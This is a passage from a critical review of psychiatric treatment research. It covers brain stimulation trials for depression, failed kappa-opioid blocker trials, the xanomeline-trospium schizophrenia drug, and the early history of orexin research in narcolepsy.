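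Better placement is a plausible reason for the gap, but the studies differed in other ways. Every patient in the later study knew that they were receiving real stimulation, and the team monitored them closely. Five patients' scores had already fallen by an average of 4.4 points before continuous stimulation began, more than a quarter of their eventual improvement. Brief test stimulation during surgery or the patients' hope of getting better might have caused some of that early drop. A convincing test would randomly assign patients to anatomical or tractography-guided placement without telling them which they received.

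The same study used a new implant that could record electrical activity as well as stimulate. Alagapan and colleagues had usable recordings from six patients, five of whom recovered fairly steadily. They trained a classifier to distinguish the first four weeks of treatment from the last four, testing it each time on a patient left out of the training data. They then condensed the differences into a single signal, which agreed with the patients' symptom ratings in more than 90% of weekly comparisons. The signal also predicted a relapse in the sixth patient.

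If this result holds up, doctors could use the signal to distinguish a bad week from a relapse and adjust the stimulation accordingly. But the training compared early recordings with late ones in people who had all improved, so some of the change might come from the brain healing around the electrodes. The signal also followed the different timing of each person's recovery, which makes this less likely, but there were only five people.

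The recordings also suggest that stimulation does more than calm area 25. Beta activity, a type of brain rhythm, fell during the first weeks, as earlier studies had found, but rose above its starting level as patients recovered. *Deep brain stimulation induces white matter remodeling* found that stimulating the same area in macaques increased the insulation around nerve fibres in one of the nearby bundles. If this also happens in people, it could help explain a slow response to stimulation.

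Researchers are also still revising the list of pathways that matter. Seas, Noor and colleagues note in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation evokes two distinct cortical responses* that stimulation produces a characteristic cortical response, but that it is unclear which nearby pathway drives it. Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Brain Pathways Linked to Sustained Improvement* (2026) names three critical bundles, while Alagapan and colleagues used four.

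### TRANSCEND

Abbott, which bought St Jude, began a second randomised trial, TRANSCEND, in 2024. Abbott (2024) announced that the FDA had given the treatment a "Breakthrough Device" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. Brian Kopell, one of the investigators, told Healthcare Brew (2024) that BROADEN was not a "failed trial" and had not proved that the treatment doesn't work. He is right on the second point, but BROADEN did fail on its primary endpoint, as Mayberg herself accepts.

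TRANSCEND addresses the complaint about time by keeping the sham comparison for 12 months, according to TrialX's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*. ClinicalTrialsFind, which reproduces the official record, lists a target of 100 participants, with the main data due in March 2027. CenterWatch still listed the trial as recruiting in June 2026. Anyone who joined then would finish the blinded year in mid-2027 at the earliest, so the March date will probably slip.

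The trial is also fairly small. If it used BROADEN's definition of response, divided patients equally between the groups and again had a 17% response rate to sham, about 43% would have to respond to active stimulation for it to have an 80% chance of success. TRANSCEND might well miss a smaller benefit that could still matter to people who have run out of other options.

Other teams continue to report impressive results from very small groups, as Mayberg did with her first six patients. In November 2026, researchers at Zhejiang University in China announced a *closed-loop* system, which records brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in response. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients improved and five reached remission, but there was no control group and no published paper.

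### SAINT and magnetic stimulation

TMS has had more success in trials, and it requires no surgery. A coil held against the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses, which generate electric currents in the cortex beneath. The FDA first cleared TMS for depression in 2008. Doctors usually aim at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in planning and attention. They often locate it by measuring the patient's head.

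The pulses can't reach area 25 directly, but researchers noticed that patients tended to do better if the coil happened to be over a spot whose activity fell when activity around area 25 rose. Nolan Williams and his colleagues at Stanford University used this observation in a protocol called SAINT (Stanford Accelerated Intelligent Neuromodulation Therapy). They scan each patient with resting-state fMRI, and software picks the spot in the left prefrontal cortex whose activity is most negatively correlated with activity around area 25. A tracking system then keeps the coil over that spot.

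SAINT also delivers five times as many pulses as a standard course of the same type of stimulation, in one week rather than six. Patients have ten short sessions a day for five days, with 1,800 pulses in each session, or 90,000 in total. The standard course delivers 600 pulses a day on 30 weekdays, or 18,000 in total.

In 2022, Eleanor Cole, Williams and colleagues published a randomised trial of SAINT in 29 people whose depression had not responded to other treatments. Four weeks after treatment, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52.5% in the 14 patients who received SAINT and by 11.1% in the 15 who received sham stimulation. At some point during those four weeks, 11 of the 14 reached remission, compared with two of the 15. The FDA cleared SAINT in September 2022.

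That is a very large effect, and the real one is probably smaller. The investigators stopped the trial early because the interim results were so good, and trials stopped for that reason tend to overestimate benefits. The sham group improved only about a fifth as much as the treated group, far less than placebo groups usually do in drug trials. Four weeks is a short follow-up for an illness that often returns. One of the investigators, Brandon Bentzley, co-founded Magnus Medical, the company that sells the system.

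Yvette Sheline and colleagues later found a similarly clear advantage over sham stimulation in 24 people with bipolar depression. Like the first trial, theirs combined intensive stimulation with a target chosen from each patient's scan, and the sham group received neither. These trials show that the combination works, but not whether patients need the scan.

Other studies suggest that the scan may add little. In 2023, Immanuel Elbau and colleagues analysed the scans of 295 people who had received ordinary TMS and found that connectivity between the stimulated spot and the region around area 25 explained only about 3% of the variation in outcome. In a British trial of 255 people, published in 2024, Richard Morriss and colleagues found no advantage for connectivity-guided stimulation over standard TMS aimed with an ordinary MRI scan. They chose the target using a different connection, so their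 result doesn't directly refute SAINT's method. In Brazil, researchers gave 100 people three sessions a day, aimed without brain scans, and this still worked better than sham.

Together, these results make the intensive schedule a more likely explanation for the benefit than the connectivity map. But the evidence about dose is mixed too. A Canadian trial found two sessions a day no better than one. The benefit may require many more sessions, or particular gaps between them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare four groups, pairing each schedule (SAINT or standard) with each target (connectivity-based or standard).

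A smaller trial will address part of this question by giving patients six weeks of active or sham TMS and testing whether the response around area 25 before treatment predicts who improves. The trial had not started recruiting when Tundra Space's *Individualized fMRI-guided TMS for Depression* listed it.

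## Kappa-opioid blockers for depression

Defenders of brain stimulation can blame a failed trial on a misplaced electrode or coil. A pill largely avoids that problem because it spreads through the whole brain, and researchers can use PET to check that it has reached its receptors. Over the past decade, academic researchers and two companies have tested pills that block the kappa-opioid receptor as treatments for depression. They checked in turn whether the drug reached the receptor, whether this changed activity in the brain's reward system, and whether patients felt better. This makes the programme the fairest recent test of whether psychiatry can develop a drug from a mechanism. The drugs reached the receptor and changed reward activity, but patients in six phase 3 trials did no better on them than on placebo.

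### Dynorphin, dopamine and the loss of pleasure

Morphine relieves pain and causes euphoria through the mu-opioid receptor. Activating the kappa receptor has nearly the opposite effect on mood. The brain's own messengers, called dynorphins, activate this receptor. *New and emerging pharmacologic treatments for MDD* links it to low mood after stress and to anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. Anhedonia is one of the main symptoms of depression, and existing antidepressants often fail to relieve it.

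The proposed explanation involves dopamine, which midbrain neurons release into the ventral striatum, a region that becomes active when an animal expects a reward. Stress increases dynorphin there, and dynorphin acts on kappa receptors at the endings of these neurons, reducing dopamine release. This should make rewards less attractive. A kappa *antagonist*, or blocker, occupies the receptor without activating it, so dynorphin can't act on it and dopamine release should recover.

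Animal experiments support much of this. Rats will work to send small electrical pulses into their own reward pathways, but after being given a drug that activates kappa receptors, they work only for a stronger current. Kappa blockers also made rats swim longer in the test that companies used to screen antidepressants. Osmind (2022) summarises animal research in which blockers relieved anhedonia by restoring normal activity in dopamine neurons.

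However, in many of the stress experiments, the animals received the blocker before the stress, whereas patients would start taking it after months of depression. The experiments also couldn't show that people with depression have too much kappa signalling.

### The fast-fail policy

Steven Paul and colleagues asked in 2010 whether drugs that were going to fail could "fail faster" and so more cheaply, according to BBRF's *Accelerating Psychiatric Drug Development*. NIMH adopted this idea as its "fast-fail" policy while Insel was director. Researchers pick a drug that reaches its target and a brain process that the target should influence. They then run a small trial whose primary endpoint is a change in that process rather than in symptoms. If the drug doesn't change the process, they drop the idea; otherwise, a large trial of its effect on symptoms is worth funding.

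Under the policy, NIMH also wanted researchers to study functions that can go wrong in several disorders, such as the response to reward, instead of one diagnosis at a time. A fast-fail trial could therefore enrol both people with depression and people with anxiety disorders, provided they all had anhedonia.

How much money this saves depends on how closely the brain process is tied to the symptom. Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidate drugs would help patients, and that the small trial passes 8 of those 10. If a tenth of the 90 useless drugs also change the brain process, 9 of them will pass, and 8 of the 17 drugs that pass (47%) will be useful. But if half of the useless drugs change it, 45 will pass, and only 8 of the 53 drugs that pass (15%) will be useful, which is barely better than the original 10%.

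### The first full test

Aticaprant, which Eli Lilly had originally developed for depression, was the first drug to go through the whole procedure. *The opioid system in depression* recounts that a trial under a later owner had ended after eight patients because recruitment was slow. But researchers already knew that the drug reached its target. In a PET study of 13 healthy people, Mika Naganawa and colleagues had found that a single 10 mg dose occupied nearly all of the brain's kappa receptors within a few hours.

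Andrew Krystal, Diego Pizzagalli and colleagues ran the fast-fail trial and published it in 2020. They enrolled 89 people who had both anhedonia and a mood or anxiety disorder. For eight weeks, 45 of them took 10 mg of aticaprant a day and 44 took a placebo, and neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking which.

The researchers measured the response to reward by scanning patients with fMRI while they played a game. A symbol shows whether the player can win money, lose money or neither in the next round. After a short wait, a target flashes, and the player has to press a button before it disappears. The primary endpoint was ventral striatum activity during the wait, when patients were anticipating a possible win.

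This activity was higher on aticaprant than on placebo, averaging 0.72 against 0.33 after adjustment for each patient's starting level, an effect size of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.99). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on aticaprant had a stronger response than about 72% of those on placebo. Patients on the drug also did better on another task, which measures how readily people learn to favour the response that is rewarded more often.

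The clinical results, which were secondary outcomes, were mixed. *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* reports that anhedonia improved significantly more on aticaprant than on placebo, but that depression and anxiety did not. According to *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, the rise in striatal activity was associated with the improvement in anhedonia. That association doesn't show that one caused the other, and a secondary result from 89 people can easily be due to chance.

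Mi Hillefors, a senior NIMH official, called the trial "the first successful implementation of the fast-fail approach" in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2020). The trial succeeded in that it produced a clear result about the brain, but whether a change of that size would help patients was a separate question.

Suppose that aticaprant works only by raising striatal activity, and that a rise of one standard deviation relieves anhedonia by *b* standard deviations. The drug's effect on anhedonia would then be

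$$0.58 \times b.$$

For the drug to match current antidepressants, which have an effect size of about 0.3 on depression, *b* would have to be about 0.5. If *b* were 0.1, the effect would be 0.06, which no patient would notice. Nobody had measured *b*, but the tiny correlations between brain scans and symptoms in large samples were a reason to expect a low value.

### Aticaprant in larger trials

Johnson & Johnson, which by then owned aticaprant, ran a phase 2 trial in people who were still depressed despite taking an antidepressant. *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist* (2024) describes the design. All the patients first took placebo for up to three weeks without knowing it. For the next six weeks they took either 10 mg of aticaprant a day or placebo, in addition to their usual antidepressant. The primary endpoint was the change in score on the Montgomery–Åsberg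 Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which runs from 0 to 60, with higher scores meaning more severe depression.

After six weeks, scores had fallen by 3.1 points more on aticaprant than on placebo, an effect size of 0.36, according to *Depressive disorders*. That is about as good as existing antidepressants. The researchers also analysed the 121 patients who had not responded to placebo in the opening weeks. Leaving out placebo responders is supposed to make a real drug effect easier to see, but here the difference shrank to 2.1 points, an effect size of 0.23. The reported p-value of 0.044 came from a one-sided test, which counts only chance results that favour the drug. The more usual two-sided test would have given about 0.09, which is not significant.

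These results were encouraging but fragile. The benefit had looked larger in patients with worse anhedonia, so Johnson & Johnson focused on them in its phase 3 programme, VENTURA. Pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out* reports that the company had expected peak sales of $1 billion to $5 billion a year. Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced in March that it was ending VENTURA because of "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population". It said aticaprant was safe and that it would consider the drug for other conditions.

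The company later posted the results of the two main trials in the EU Clinical Trials Register (2025). The main analysis of VENTURA-1 covered 313 people with moderate to severe anhedonia. Their depression scores fell by 12.3 points on aticaprant and 11.4 on placebo, a difference of 0.9 in the drug's favour (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 3.2). The difference had narrowed from 1.7 points two weeks earlier. In VENTURA-2, whose main analysis also covered 313 people, scores fell by 10.0 points on aticaprant and 9.4 on placebo.

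Combining the two trials gives an average benefit of about 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 2.4. Aticaprant may therefore have a small effect on depression, but a benefit as large as the 3.1 points seen in phase 2 is unlikely.

The drug was supposed to relieve anhedonia, but the results for that symptom were no better. The investigators measured it with a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning less anhedonia. Scores rose by 12.0 points on aticaprant and 10.5 on placebo in VENTURA-1, and by 8.8 and 8.2 in VENTURA-2. Chance alone could easily produce either difference.

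The company stopped a third trial, VENTURA-7, early. Among the 68 patients with scores at six weeks, depression had improved slightly more on placebo, according to the Priority Review (2026), which publishes automated summaries of trial records.

### Navacaprant

Neumora, a smaller American company, was developing another kappa blocker, navacaprant. Fierce Biotech's *Neumora to lay off 35% of staff* reports that the company launched in 2021 with $500 million, believing that advances in neuroscience would let it choose the right patients for each drug. Navacaprant had also done well in phase 2, reducing depression significantly more than placebo after four and eight weeks, according to ConsultantLive.

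Neumora then ran three phase 3 trials of the same design, called KOASTAL. Patients took either 80 mg of navacaprant or a placebo once a day for six weeks, without another antidepressant. They needed a MADRS score of at least 25 to enroll, but the company did not select them for anhedonia.

Neumora (2025) announced in January that KOASTAL-1 had failed. Depression scores fell by 12.5 points on both navacaprant and placebo, and the drug was no better than placebo for anhedonia either. The company drew attention to the women in the trial, whose scores fell by 14.0 points on navacaprant and 11.4 on placebo (p = 0.072). But the men's scores fell by 10.6 points on navacaprant and 13.8 on placebo. Neumora gave no p-value for the men. If their scores varied about as much as the women's, it would have been about 0.05, so the evidence that navacaprant was worse than placebo for men was at least as strong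 as the evidence that it helped women.

Neumora paused the other two trials to change their design (Clinical Trials Arena, March 2025), then resumed them. In June 2026, the company announced that both had failed and that it was giving up on navacaprant (Neumora, 2026). Among the 426 patients who joined after the redesign, scores fell by 12.1 points on both navacaprant and placebo. The announcement gave no separate results for women, although the company would have had good reason to publish a benefit if it had found one.

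| Phase 3 trial | Drug | Patients in main analysis | Fall in MADRS score on drug | Fall on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENTURA-1 | Aticaprant | 313 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| VENTURA-2 | Aticaprant | 313 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| VENTURA-7 (stopped early) | Aticaprant | 68 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| KOASTAL-1 | Navacaprant | 383 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| KOASTAL-2 | Navacaprant | 430 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| KOASTAL-3 | Navacaprant | 422 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

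Averaged over the three KOASTAL trials, navacaprant did about 0.1 points worse than placebo on the depression scale. The trials included more than 1,200 patients, so a true average benefit of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. For comparison, an effect size of 0.3 would be roughly 3 points on this scale.

### Why the drugs failed

The dose was probably not too low, at least for aticaprant. The phase 3 trials used the same 10 mg that had filled nearly all the receptors in the PET study, so a higher dose could hardly have done more. Side effects also suggest that the drug was active. In VENTURA-1, 12% of patients on aticaprant reported itching, compared with 2% on placebo. Drugs that activate kappa receptors relieve itching, and doctors give one to kidney patients for that purpose, so a blocker might well cause it. The itching could come from receptors outside the brain, but it does show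 that patients took the drug and that it had an effect.

Large improvements on placebo could have hidden a small benefit from aticaprant, but probably not a useful one. In VENTURA-2, only 28% of patients on placebo saw their depression scores fall by half or more, and only 16% reached remission, which left plenty of room for a drug to do better. If aticaprant had worked as well as it seemed to in phase 2, the difference should have been detectable.

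Another possibility is that the patients were too varied. If the drug improved a fifth of them by 5 points and the rest not at all, the average benefit would be 1 point, which these trials can't rule out. But Johnson & Johnson had already tried to avoid this by selecting patients with anhedonia. Anhedonia may have several causes, and *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* says that most depression trials measure it crudely and only as a secondary outcome. A subgroup that responds to kappa blockers may exist, but nobody has shown how to identify it.

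That leaves two explanations, and both could be true. One is that kappa receptors may have little to do with depression in most patients, whatever their role in stressed rats. Two different drugs failed, one added to an antidepressant and the other taken alone, so the problem probably isn't specific to one drug. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease*, a 2026 review, concluded from KOASTAL-1 alone that the result "substantially tempers confidence" in kappa blockers as antidepressants, and five more trials now support that conclusion. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 1,242 patients that found no significant benefit from buprenorphine combined with samidorphan. This is weaker evidence because buprenorphine acts on mu receptors as well as blocking kappa receptors.

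The other explanation is that striatal activity was a poor stand-in for the symptom. Aticaprant may have strengthened the brain's response to a possible win without making patients enjoy their lives more. Anticipating a few dollars in a scanner is a small part of pleasure, and the ventral striatum is only one of the brain regions involved in it.

The data favour a combination of these two explanations. Blocking kappa receptors does not usefully relieve depression in most patients, and the brain measure failed to predict this. Nobody knows whether striatal activity rose in the VENTURA patients. The 2020 result came from one small trial, and its confidence interval included effects close to zero. VENTURA-1's registered endpoints are symptom scores, measures of daily functioning and side effects, with no brain scans. If the company had scanned even 100 of the patients, it could have learned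 whether the drug raised striatal activity without relieving depression or failed to raise it this time.

In 2023, Paul and Potter called the programme "one of the best examples" of using a drug's effect on the brain to justify an expensive trial, and wrote that aticaprant might become the first approved kappa blocker for depression. They predicted that success rates would "undoubtedly improve" if companies advanced only drugs that changed a relevant brain process. Paul had helped to propose the approach in 2010, and NIMH's *Fast-Fail Trial Shows New Approach to Identifying Brain Targets for Clinical Treatments* lists Potter as a co-author of the 2020 trial paper.

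One failure doesn't refute that prediction, because some ineffective drugs will pass even a good screening test. But the policy was meant to save money by stopping such drugs early, and this drug went on to trials with more than a thousand patients. Researchers could make the test stricter by first checking that treatments known to relieve anhedonia also change the brain measure, and that the size of the change predicts how much each patient improves.

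## Xanomeline-trospium for schizophrenia

Xanomeline relieved psychosis before anyone could explain why, whereas the kappa blockers came from a theory about the brain and did not help patients. In September 2024 the FDA approved xanomeline combined with trospium for adults with schizophrenia. The combination, sold as Cobenfy, is the first approved schizophrenia drug that does not block dopamine receptors.

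### An Alzheimer's drug that relieved psychosis

People with Alzheimer's disease lose many of the neurons that release *acetylcholine*, a messenger involved in memory. In the early 1990s, Eli Lilly developed xanomeline to compensate for the loss by activating some of acetylcholine's receptors directly. The drug seemed unusually free of side effects in early testing. *Xanomeline* (1997) reported that it did not cause the tremor and salivation typical of less selective drugs of this kind.

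In *Effects of xanomeline, a selective muscarinic receptor agonist, on cognitive function* (1997), Bodick, Offen and colleagues gave 343 people with Alzheimer's disease one of three doses of xanomeline or a placebo for six months. The highest dose improved cognition modestly. Patients on xanomeline also had fewer hallucinations, delusions and vocal outbursts, and the benefit grew with the dose. Paul and Potter, who both co-authored the paper, later described the effect on psychotic symptoms as "quite dramatic", but conceded that it was not one of the trial's planned endpoints and would not survive strict statistical scrutiny.

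Bodick and colleagues report that at the highest dose, 52% of patients dropped out because of side effects, mostly in the gut, and about one in eight fainted.

In 2008, researchers published a trial of xanomeline in 20 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. According to *New and emerging treatments for schizophrenia*, symptoms improved significantly more on the drug than on placebo. But with ten people in each group, a difference had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. All the patients also took placebo for the first week, so those who then switched to xanomeline may have felt the change and guessed what they were taking.

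The gut problems persisted, and Lilly stopped developing the drug. In 2012 it licensed xanomeline to Karuna, then a start-up, for an initial payment of $100,000.

### Why trospium reduces the side effects

Acetylcholine acts on two families of receptors. Xanomeline activates the *muscarinic* family, which has five members, M1 to M5. M1 is common in the cortex and hippocampus, and M4 is common in the striatum, where it helps limit dopamine release. Xanomeline activates these two more strongly than the others.

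Nerves outside the brain also use acetylcholine to control the stomach, bowel, sweat glands and salivary glands, mostly through M2 and M3 receptors. Xanomeline is only partly selective for M1 and M4, so a dose high enough to affect the brain also stimulates receptors in these organs. The gut contracts and the glands secrete, which causes nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, sweating and drooling.

Trospium, a treatment for overactive bladder, blocks all five muscarinic receptors. It barely enters the brain because its molecules carry a permanent electric charge. The cells lining the brain's blood vessels are sealed tightly together, so most drugs can get in only by dissolving through the cells' fatty membranes, which charged molecules do very poorly. When someone takes both drugs, trospium therefore competes with xanomeline in the gut, while xanomeline acts almost unopposed in the brain.

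Karuna tested the idea in 2016 on 70 healthy volunteers. *Evidence of trospium's ability to mitigate cholinergic adverse events related to xanomeline* (Breier, Brannan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 64% of those taking xanomeline alone had at least one of the five expected side effects, compared with 34% of those taking the combination. Xanomeline reached the same level in the blood in both groups, so trospium did not reduce the side effects by keeping xanomeline out of the body.

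This trial was weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. In the two days before anyone took xanomeline, 33% of the volunteers on placebo reported one of these side effects, compared with 6% of those on trospium, a gap almost as large as the final one. The volunteers' own ratings of severity, the key planned measure, did not clearly differ between the groups. However, those on the combination produced about a third less saliva, which is harder to attribute to chance differences in what volunteers reported.

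Karuna's first trial in patients was more convincing. *Cross-diagnostic determinants of cognitive functioning* reports that 20% of patients on the combination stopped treatment, compared with 21% on placebo, and that nobody on the combination fainted. Two of the most common complaints were constipation and a dry mouth. Xanomeline alone causes diarrhoea and drooling, so trospium was evidently blocking its effects in the gut and glands, in some patients too strongly.

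### The EMERGENT trials

That trial was EMERGENT-1, which was phase 2 and had 182 patients. Two phase 3 trials followed, EMERGENT-2 with 252 patients and EMERGENT-3 with 256. All three enrolled people in hospital with acute psychosis, who stopped their other antipsychotics and took either the combination or a placebo twice a day for five weeks. The primary endpoint was the change in score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which runs from 30 to 210, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Patients started at just under 100 on average.

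Scores fell more on the drug than on placebo, by 11.6 points in EMERGENT-1 (effect size 0.75), 9.6 in EMERGENT-2 (0.61) and 8.4 in EMERGENT-3 (0.60). An effect size of 0.6 means that the average patient on the drug did better than about 73% of those on placebo.

Three positive trials in a row are rare in recent psychiatry, and they leave little doubt that the drug relieves acute psychosis. They don't show that it works better than older antipsychotics, because none of them included one for comparison. Most of those older drugs have effect sizes between about 0.3 and 0.6 against placebo. The new drug's advantage is that it does not seem to cause the weight gain and movement problems that make many people stop taking antipsychotics. It is less convenient, because patients have to take it twice a day on an empty stomach. *Xanomeline-Trospium* also lists urinary obstruction and untreated narrow-angle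 glaucoma as reasons not to take it.

The evidence is weakest for cognition, which xanomeline was designed to improve. According to *Pharmacological Treatment of Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*, the main analysis of cognitive tests in EMERGENT-1 found no significant benefit. The researchers found a benefit only in two analyses they had not planned in advance, one that removed outliers and one limited to patients with clear impairment.

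### Emraclidine

If xanomeline works mainly through M4, a drug that acts only on M4 should relieve psychosis without upsetting the gut, so it wouldn't need trospium. Experiments in mice supported the idea that xanomeline works through M4. In mice bred without the receptor, the drug largely lost its ability to counteract amphetamine, which raises dopamine.

Cerevel Therapeutics developed emraclidine on this reasoning. The drug binds to the M4 receptor at a different site from acetylcholine and strengthens the receptor's response to acetylcholine. In an early trial with 81 patients, two dosing schedules lowered PANSS scores by 12.7 and 11.1 points more than placebo, about the same advantage xanomeline-trospium had in EMERGENT-1. AbbVie then bought Cerevel for $8.7 billion.

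In November 2024, less than two months after Cobenfy's approval, AbbVie announced that emraclidine had failed in both of its phase 2 trials, EMPOWER-1 and EMPOWER-2. Over six weeks, the average advantage over placebo across the four dose groups was only about 1.2 points, and one group did worse than placebo.

Patients on placebo improved a lot in these trials, which could have hidden some of emraclidine's benefit. But that can't be the whole explanation, because patients on emraclidine also improved less than patients on xanomeline-trospium had in the two phase 3 EMERGENT trials. M1 may matter more than Cerevel assumed. Another possibility is that emraclidine does too little because it only strengthens the receptor's response to acetylcholine, whereas xanomeline activates the receptor even without acetylcholine. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

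Another M4 drug, Neurocrine Biosciences' direclidine, has done somewhat better. It activates the receptor directly, as xanomeline does. In a phase 2 trial, its lowest dose beat placebo by 7.5 points, but the higher doses did not clearly work, which is an odd pattern for a real effect. Neurocrine has taken the drug into phase 3.

### ARISE and ADEPT

Bristol Myers Squibb bought Karuna for $14 billion and then tested Cobenfy in other groups of patients. The ARISE trial enrolled 386 people whose symptoms persisted despite an antipsychotic, and they took either Cobenfy or a placebo alongside that drug for six weeks. In April 2025 the company announced that the trial had missed its primary endpoint. Scores fell by about 2 points more on Cobenfy than on placebo (p = 0.11). PharmaVoice reports that the company still called the data "encouraging". The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from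 roughly −0.5 to 4.5, so a benefit of the size seen in the EMERGENT trials is very unlikely in these patients.

| Trial | Drug and daily dose | Fall in PANSS score on drug | Fall on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGENT-1 | Xanomeline-trospium | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| EMERGENT-2 | Xanomeline-trospium | 21.2 | 11.6 |
| EMERGENT-3 | Xanomeline-trospium | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| EMPOWER-1 | Emraclidine, 10 mg | 14.7 | 13.5 |
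| EMPOWER-1 | Emraclidine, 30 mg | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| EMPOWER-2 | Emraclidine, 15 mg | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| EMPOWER-2 | Emraclidine, 30 mg | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| ARISE | Xanomeline-trospium, added to an antipsychotic | 14.3 | 12.2 |

One possible reason is that the two treatments overlap. If xanomeline works by reducing dopamine release, it may add little in someone whose dopamine receptors are already blocked. The ARISE patients were also less acutely ill, which left less room for improvement.

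The ADEPT trials test the drug as a treatment for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease, where investigators first noticed the effect. In ADEPT-1, all patients take the drug for 12 weeks and are then randomly assigned to continue it or switch to placebo, so that researchers can compare how soon they relapse. ADEPT-2 and ADEPT-4 test whether the drug relieves psychosis. The company expected results from ADEPT-2 by the end of 2025, but postponed them after finding irregularities at some trial sites. Fierce Pharma's *Bristol Myers delays Cobenfy Alzheimer’s psychosis readout again amid another quarterly beat* (2026) reports that results from all three trials are now due in 2027, because enrolment has been slow and fewer ADEPT-1 patients than expected have relapsed. The low number of relapses could mean that the drug works, but the company acknowledged that the placebo group might also be doing unusually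 well.

In November 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb released the first results from the open-label parts of the programme. Over the first 12 weeks of ADEPT-1, the average score for hallucinations and delusions fell by 12.0 points from a starting level of 14.4. That is a large drop, but there was no placebo group to compare it with. Serious adverse events occurred in 5% of patients. The placebo-controlled results remain blinded, so nearly thirty years after the unplanned finding of 1997, there are still no results from a proper test in the kind of patients it came from.

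Few doctors have started prescribing xanomeline-trospium for schizophrenia so far. *Bristol Myers Squibb Aktie* (2026) reports sales of only $57 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### How much did knowledge of mechanism contribute?

Paul and Potter say that Lilly's investigators noticed the effect on psychosis "serendipitously". They are credible because both worked on the 1997 trial, and Paul, who became Karuna's chief executive, might have preferred to present its drug as the product of rational design. Like imipramine, xanomeline turned out to treat a different illness from the one its developers had in mind.

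Still, the discovery was only partly luck. Xanomeline existed because Lilly had a reason to activate muscarinic receptors in Alzheimer's disease, and the investigators had chosen to record behavioural symptoms as well as memory. There was also earlier evidence of a link to psychosis. In 1957, Carl Pfeiffer and Elizabeth Jenney reported that arecoline, a muscarinic drug found in betel nuts, gave some patients with schizophrenia brief periods of lucidity. But that was another clinical observation, and hardly anyone followed it up.

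According to *Novel opportunities for treating complex neuropsychiatric and neurocognitive conditions*, researchers combined evidence from animals, brain imaging and postmortem tissue into a "muscarinic hypothesis of schizophrenia" only in 2007, ten years after the Alzheimer's trial. Paul and Potter argue that this kind of work gave companies the basis for turning xanomeline into a new antipsychotic. That is plausible, because a company is more likely to keep working on a drug that half the patients can't tolerate if it has some idea why the drug works.

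Knowledge of mechanism helped most clearly in pairing xanomeline with trospium. Karuna reasoned correctly from where the receptors are and which molecules can enter the brain, but this did not require brain scanners, gene sequencing or optogenetics. Since the 1970s, neurologists have similarly given Parkinson's patients levodopa with carbidopa, which stays out of the brain and reduces levodopa's side effects in the rest of the body. Trospium was already on sale in Europe when the 1997 trial was published, so somebody could have tried the combination more than a decade earlier than Karuna did.

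Emraclidine was a harder test of the theory, because its developers had to know which of xanomeline's actions relieves psychosis. They chose M4, based on good animal evidence and an encouraging small trial, but the drug failed. Researchers therefore understand the side effects of xanomeline-trospium, an effective antipsychotic, much better than its benefits. Companies are still developing drugs that target M1 and M4. *Phase 2 Clinical Study Initiated* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Neurocrine has begun testing a drug that activates M1 more than M4, to improve cognition in Alzheimer's disease.

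## Orexin drugs and brexanolone

Orexin drugs and brexanolone are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that knowing a mechanism does not lead to treatments. Researchers identified the brain signal missing in narcolepsy, orexin, and then designed a drug to replace it, which the FDA approved on 5 August 2026. The same discovery had already led to a sleeping pill. Brexanolone, a drug for postpartum depression, also came from a theory about the brain, though one with less evidence behind it.

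### How researchers found the cause of narcolepsy

People with *narcolepsy type 1* keep falling asleep during the day and have *cataplexy*, a sudden muscle weakness that laughter or another strong emotion can set off. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University began breeding dogs with the condition. *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University* recounts that two affected Doberman littermates joined the colony in 1975 and a litter of affected puppies followed in July 1976. In Dobermans and Labradors, a single recessive gene caused the disease. Many investigators refused to believe that the dogs had narcolepsy.

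Human narcolepsy is inherited much less predictably. When one identical twin has it, the other usually does not. Emmanuel Mignot and his Stanford colleagues therefore concentrated on the dogs and began searching for the gene responsible in 1989. Two years later they found a stretch of DNA that dogs with narcolepsy always inherited. It resembled part of an antibody gene, which suggested an immune cause, but the resemblance was a coincidence. The stretch was on the same chromosome as the narcolepsy gene, however, and the team eventually narrowed the search to a small region with two known genes.

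Meanwhile, two other groups, neither of them studying narcolepsy, had discovered a new brain messenger. Luis de Lecea and colleagues reported it in 1998 after looking for genes active only in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. A few weeks later, Takeshi Sakurai, Masashi Yanagisawa and colleagues reported the same messenger, which they had found by testing brain extracts on receptors with no known partner. De Lecea's group called it hypocretin, and Sakurai's called it *orexin*, from the Greek for appetite, because it made animals eat more.

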